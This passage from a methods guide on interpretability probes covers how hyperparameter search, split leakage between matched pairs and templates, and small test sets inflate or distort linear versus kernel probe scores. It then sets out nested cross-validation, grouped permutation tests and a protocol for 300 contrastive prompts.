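Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated data sets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features, imitating measurements of gene activity. Half the samples had each label, and the labels were unrelated to the features, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50 per cent. On at least 1,000 such sets, they tuned a classifier that assigned each sample to the nearer of two class averages and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. The cross-validation error at the selected settings averaged 37.8 per cent for the nearest-average classifier and 41.7 per cent for the support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was more than 20 points too low.

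In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) found a smaller effect on 13 benchmark problems, most with a few hundred training examples. They used kernel ridge regression with an RBF kernel, which has only two settings to tune. Choosing these settings once on all the data, instead of separately within each fold, made the error rate look lower on all 13 problems, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points.

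Differences of this size can change which method appears better. Another common shortcut reuses settings chosen on the first five training sets. With it, kernel ridge regression appeared significantly better than two other methods, but an unbiased test found no significant difference. Applying the shortcut to every method did not make the comparison fair, because it helped some methods more than others. Similarly, a kernel probe with three settings can gain more from a biased test than a linear probe with one setting.

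A hyperparameter search can also select a worse classifier. Cawley and Talbot compared the ordinary RBF kernel with a version that has a separate bandwidth for each feature. The second kernel includes the first as a special case, so with ideal settings it would do at least as well. It had the better selection score on 11 of 13 problems, but made more errors on test data in eight of those 11. On heart disease data with 170 training examples and 13 features, the selection score improved from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), while the test error rose from 16.7 to 22.8 per cent. For activations with 2,048 entries, such a kernel would have 2,048 bandwidths to tune.

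### The best of 71 guesses

The bias depends mainly on how many settings are compared and how noisy each score is. Suppose a researcher holds out 75 of 300 prompts and tries 71 kernel settings, as many as Raval and colleagues tried, though they scored settings by reconstruction error instead of accuracy. If every setting performs at chance, each accuracy score averages 50 per cent with a standard deviation of √(0.25/75), or 5.8 points. The highest of 71 independent scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting should score about 64 per cent.

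| Independent settings, all guessing | Best score on 50 prompts | On 75 prompts | On 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 59% | 54% |
| 71 | 67% | 64% | 57% |

In practice, the scores of different settings are correlated. Two similar bandwidths give nearly the same predictions, so trying both adds little chance of getting a high score by luck. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the best score's expected excess over 50 per cent is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of the 71 settings would score about 56 per cent instead of 64 per cent on 75 prompts.

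In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl measured how much selecting the best of many classifiers lowers the estimated error, using a realistic mixture of methods. They shuffled the labels of two real gene data sets and applied 124 variants of ten classifiers. The median lowest error among the variants was 31 per cent for colon cancer and 41 per cent for prostate cancer.

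The prostate result is clearer evidence of selection bias than the colon result because the 102 prostate samples are split nearly equally between the two classes. The colon data contain 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, so a classifier that always answers "tumour" has an error of only 35 per cent. The prostate error of 41 per cent is about what the best of 20 independent guessers would achieve, so the 124 variants behaved like a much smaller number of independent ones.

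Boulesteix and Strobl correctly tuned several of their classifiers using only the training data, but choosing the best classifier afterwards still biased the result. A researcher who tries a linear, an RBF and a neural probe and reports the best one introduces the same bias, however carefully they tuned each probe.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repeats the choice of settings inside each training set. With 300 prompts, it can work as follows.

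1. Set aside one outer fold of 60 prompts.
2. Divide the other 240 prompts into four inner folds. For each setting, train on three inner folds, test on the fourth, and average the scores over the four possible choices.
3. Take the setting with the best average and refit it on all 240 prompts.
4. Score the refitted probe on the 60 prompts set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

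With 12 settings, this takes 5 × (12 × 4 + 1), or 245 fits. Kernel ridge regression has a shortcut for the inner loop. Cawley and Talbot give the error on training point i when the fit leaves out that point:

rᵢ = αᵢ / (C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where C is the matrix K + λI with an extra row and column for the offset. A single matrix inversion therefore gives all the leave-one-out errors. With matched pairs, leaving out one prompt would keep its partner in the training set, but the formula extends to whole pairs. The researcher takes the 2-by-2 block of C⁻¹ that belongs to the pair and multiplies the inverse of this block by the pair's two α values.

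Every step that uses the labels belongs inside the cross-validation loop, including the choice of layer and token position. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which selecting features using all the data gave error rates near zero even though the classes did not differ. Steps that ignore the labels, such as centring the activations or computing the median distance, usually do less harm, but they are easy to include as well.

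The final score describes the whole procedure, because the selected settings may differ between outer folds. If the selected bandwidths vary widely, the data do not determine the scale of any curve, and the researcher should report this. To get one probe for later use, the researcher runs steps 2 and 3 on all 300 prompts.

Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation removed most of the bias. It estimated the RBF machine's error at 35.3 per cent on data with ten informative features, where the true error was 32.0 per cent. It estimated the class-average method's error at 54.2 per cent on data without signal, where the true error was 50.0 per cent. They attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but this cannot explain the second, because the true error without a signal is 50 per cent at any sample size.

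A more likely cause is that holding out one sample leaves 19 from its own class and 20 from the other. The average of the 19 is noisier, so it tends to lie farther from a new point, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class. Keeping the classes balanced in every training set avoids this.

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix describe nested cross-validation as the standard way to avoid tuning bias. They propose a smoother version that takes a weighted average of the errors at all settings. They also suggest using such corrections when choosing between methods.

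### Keeping templates and pairs together

Nested cross-validation does not prevent inflated scores if related prompts end up on both sides of a split. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates, and all ten prompts from a template share a label, as can happen when the label records whether the model refused. A random five-fold split would put about eight of each template's ten prompts in the training set. A classifier with a local kernel could then label the rest correctly from their similarity to those eight, scoring close to 100 per cent even if a coin toss had decided each template's label. With the same coin-toss labels, holding out whole templates would bring the score back to about 50 per cent.

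Hai and Li scored the same data with random splits and with splits that kept each sentence context together. Random splits raised the AUC by at most 0.011. The effect was small because every context appeared with both groups, so recognising a context did not help predict the label. Prompts collected from real conversations lack this balance. Hai and Li suggest using the difference between the two scores as an easy test for leakage.

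Splitting matched pairs causes the opposite error. In a random five-fold split of 150 pairs, about 80 per cent of the test prompts have their partner in the training set. The partner is usually the nearest neighbour and has the opposite label. If the pairs share no concept direction, a nearest-neighbour rule gets these prompts wrong and about half of the rest right, so its accuracy is about 10 per cent.

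The problem persists with a broader kernel. In the earlier example with the median bandwidth, a prompt had a similarity of 0.98 to its partner and about 0.61 to every other prompt. With λ at 0.1, the partner alone pulls the kernel ridge score of a test prompt labelled +1 to about −0.76, while the contributions of intact pairs nearly cancel.

Splitting contrastive pairs between the training and test sets can lower the score, but a strong concept direction can outweigh this effect, and templates shared between the sets can raise the score. A plausible score therefore doesn't show that the split is sound. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests that pairs were split, and reversing the probe's sign would not fix that.

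A grouped split prevents both errors by keeping each contrastive pair, and all prompts built from the same template, on the same side of the split. The claim determines how large the groups should be. Holding out templates tests whether the method generalizes to new wording, but a claim about new topics requires holding out whole topics.

### What a small test can show

A score of 70 per cent on 50 held-out prompts, as in the HaluEval-Wild comparison, has a standard error of 6.5 points, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 57 to 83 per cent. With 300 prompts, the interval for the same score runs from about 65 to 75 per cent. Both intervals assume independent prompts, and shared templates usually make the true uncertainty larger.

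Testing two probes on the same prompts allows a more precise comparison, because only the prompts on which they disagree matter. Suppose a kernel probe gets 35 of 50 prompts right, a linear probe gets 32, and they disagree on nine. The kernel probe must then be right on six of those nine and the linear probe on three. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about half the time. With 300 prompts and the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 18, and 54 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 2 per cent of the time.

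Repeats of cross-validation on the same prompts should not count as independent samples, because counting them that way makes chance results look significant. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires a score at least 1.64 standard deviations above chance. A researcher who treats five repeats as independent divides the standard deviation by √5, so a score only 0.74 true standard deviations above chance passes. Luck alone produces a score that high about 23 per cent of the time.

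This agrees with Hai and Li's noise tests, described earlier, where the rate was 22 to 32 per cent without the setting that duplicated points. The problem grows with the number of tests. Even when they counted the five repeats as one sample, a family of 24 tests on pure noise gave at least one false positive 83 to 95 per cent of the time. Combining the wider margin described earlier with a threshold 24 times stricter reduced this to 3 per cent or less.

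A test can also be too small to find a real effect. Hai and Li give a formula for the number of held-out prompts needed to detect a given AUC:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 (AUC − 0.5)²)

For a one-sided 5 per cent test that detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 6.2, so a single held-out set of 75 prompts can reliably detect an AUC of about 0.67. Cross-validation tests on all 300 prompts, but its scores vary more, so Hai and Li roughly double the required number of prompts, which makes the detectable AUC about 0.62. They recommend calling a null result below this limit underpowered, because it is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

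### Permutation tests that repeat the whole analysis

A permutation test applies the shuffled-label control to the whole analysis. After each shuffle, the researcher reruns every step that used the labels, including the search over layers, kernels and penalties, and records the final score. The p-value comes from the formula given earlier for random networks, with shuffles in place of networks. Repeating the 245 fits above for each of 199 shuffles takes about 49,000 fits, which is practical for kernel ridge regression on 240 prompts.

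A permutation test needs to repeat the whole search for settings each time the labels are shuffled. If a researcher picks the best of 71 settings using the real labels and scores 64 per cent by luck, refitting only that setting on shuffled labels gives scores around 50 per cent, which makes the 64 look impressive. Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels also gives scores around 64 per cent. The full test therefore gives a valid p-value even when selection has inflated the score, but the score itself remains too high.

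The shuffle has to preserve how labels are grouped by pair or template. For matched pairs, the researcher tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. If all prompts from a template share a label, the researcher shuffles labels between templates. An unrestricted shuffle would sometimes give both halves of a pair the same label, which never happens in the real data and would make a local kernel behave differently.

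A small p-value doesn't show that the relation between activations and labels is curved, because a linear relation would produce one too. To test a kernel's advantage, the researcher can fit the tuned linear probe, calibrate its predicted probabilities on held-out prompts, and draw new labels from those probabilities. Calibration matters because a linear probe that fits its training prompts perfectly is far too confident. Running the linear and kernel analyses on many sets of redrawn labels shows how large a gain the kernel achieves when the true rule is linear.

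### Why reconstruction error cannot choose a kernel for a concept

Kernel PCA doesn't use labels, so researchers may choose its kernel by how well it reconstructs held-out activations. This guards against curves that fit only the training prompts, but the chosen kernel may still miss the concept, as with Curveball's search. Suppose the concept accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the activations. A kernel that leaves 10 per cent of the variance unexplained may miss the concept entirely, while one that leaves 12 per cent unexplained may capture it.

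*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed as one of four ways that interpretability studies fail. More data does not correct it, because that only makes the estimate of reconstruction error more precise, and the claim is about a different quantity.

Held-out reconstruction error in a kernel's feature space never rises as components are added, so it can't be used to decide when to stop adding them. It is also hard to compare between kernels because its units differ from kernel to kernel. For example, a very wide RBF kernel maps all prompts to nearly the same point, so its error is tiny even though it captures nothing. Converting the reconstructions back to activations restores common units, but the error then also depends on the approximate inverse used for the conversion.

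Testing a claim about a concept requires a measure that involves the concept. One option is to reconstruct both halves of each held-out pair and calculate how much of the difference between them is preserved. The baseline should be a degree-1 kernel with the same number of components and the same kind of inverse. If the baseline preserves the difference equally well, the nonlinearity has not measurably helped to capture the concept.

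### Adding flexibility in steps

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, show a good way to test whether a complicated map is necessary. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two instructions. One instruction might ask for a story's topic and the other for its emotion. They then looked for a single map that would turn the activations under the first instruction into those under the second.

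| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | a constant shift |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | rotation or reflection, and one scale factor |
| Rigid, axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | a separate scale for each rotated axis |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | any linear mixing of entries |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | a neural network with 512 hidden units |

Each map was fitted on four fifths of the stimuli, and its squared error was measured on the rest. A map's score is the fraction by which it reduces the error compared with using no map, and each step's contribution is the change in score from the previous map. Because the scores come from held-out stimuli, a step that mostly adds overfitting can have a negative contribution.

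Translation explained the largest share of the change, followed by the affine step and then the first rigid step. The nonlinear step explained one of the smallest shares. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the activation at the last token with its mapped version and let the model continue. Translation alone moved the answers substantially towards the second instruction, and each further step brought them closer. The nonlinear map best reproduced the distances between stimuli, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis-wise scaling.

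They fixed the penalty and the network's settings in advance, so tuning could not inflate the scores. However, poor settings could hide a real gain. The penalty matters a great deal because an affine map between activations with 4,096 entries has nearly 17 million coefficients, and the largest training sets had only 1,536 stimuli.

The last step also removes some flexibility. A network with 512 hidden units can produce outputs in at most 512 directions around a fixed point, so it cannot reproduce every affine map on 4,096 entries. This bottleneck may partly explain the network's small contribution. Fitting the network to the errors left by the affine map would solve the problem, because a network with zero output would then leave the affine result unchanged.

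One of the paper's data sets contains the same content written in six styles. The paper describes folds balanced by category but doesn't mention keeping the six versions together. If they were split across folds, a map could do better on a held-out passage because it had seen the same content in another style.

For contrastive prompts, a similar sequence could start with difference-in-means, then move to a regularized linear probe, then to quadratic terms in a few components, and finally to an RBF kernel. The gain at each step shows how much the added flexibility helps. Comparing difference-in-means directly with an RBF kernel would not separate the benefit of curvature from the benefit of regularization or of correcting for the spread within each group.

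### How to spend 300 prompts

The number of prompts needed depends on how varied the concept is. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, with eight random draws at each size. When the model generating the conversations had a detailed description of the test conversations, Gemma-3-27B-IT probes that detect high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 samples, while those that detect whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed at least 350.

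Most of the difference came from coverage of different kinds of conversation. Within a single kind, a probe typically made half of its total improvement with 7 to 11 samples, whatever the concept. But when trained on one kind and tested on the others, a high-stakes probe had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for an instruction-following probe. For a concept like instruction following, a wider range of prompts would help more than 300 prompts from one template.

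These sample counts somewhat understate the data needed, because they leave out the 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. The probes also scored each token linearly, and a kernel may need more data.

### A protocol for 300 prompts

The following protocol tests whether a kernel probe predicts a concept better than a linear probe. It assumes 150 matched pairs, ten from each of 15 templates.

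1. **State the claim.** Before looking at any scores, write down the main measure and the smallest gain that would matter, such as 5 points of accuracy.
2. **Check the prompts.** Cover the kinds of prompt that the claim is about, balance length and answer letters between the two groups, and remove near-duplicates. If the claim extends to another format, write a separate test set in that format.
3. **Assign the folds.** Put three whole templates in each of five outer folds. Build the four inner folds from whole templates too.
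4. **Fix the sequence of probes.** Use difference-in-means, a regularized linear probe, a degree-2 kernel on the first ten principal components, and an RBF kernel. The degree-2 probe then has only 66 coefficients. Allow each probe about a dozen settings at most, and tune the penalty separately for each, since the same λ can leave very different effective degrees of freedom.
5. **Run nested cross-validation.** Use the same outer folds for every probe. Fix the layer and token position in advance or choose them in the inner loop. Repeat with several assignments of templates to folds, and count the average as one result.
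6. **Measure uncertainty by template.** Calculate the kernel's gain over the linear probe within each template, and base the interval on these 15 numbers.
7. **Run the null tests.** Repeat the whole analysis on shuffled labels and on labels drawn from the linear probe. For a claim about what the model has learned, add the random-network control described earlier.
8. **Vary the sample size.** Repeat the analysis with random subsets of the training templates. If the kernel's gain is still rising at the full size, more data may change the conclusion.

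Suppose the kernel's gain averages 3 points over the 15 templates, with a standard deviation of 9 points between templates. The standard error is 9/√15, or 2.3 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −2 to 8 points. This interval is slightly too narrow, because the folds share training data. The table shows how to report this and other results when the smallest gain that matters is 5 points.

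| Interval for the kernel's gain | What to report |
|---|---|
| 6 to 14 points | The kernel predicts better on prompts of this kind, by enough to matter |
| 1 to 9 points | The kernel predicts better, but the gain may be too small to matter |
| −3 to 3 points | Any gain is smaller than 5 points |
| −2 to 8 points | The data cannot decide |

In the last case, the researcher should give the interval and say that it includes both no gain and a gain large enough to matter. This result does not justify concluding that the representation is linear or that it is curved. The report should also state the gain that the design could have detected, here about 7 points with 80 per cent probability. The researcher may still choose the linear probe because it is simpler, as long as the report presents this as a practical choice.

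The report can also estimate how much more data would settle the question. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 80 templates, or 1,600 prompts at the same 20 per template. Writing more prompts for the existing 15 templates would help less, because it would not reduce the differences between templates. Trying more kernels on the same 300 prompts until the interval excludes zero would bring back the selection bias that the nested loops are meant to prevent.
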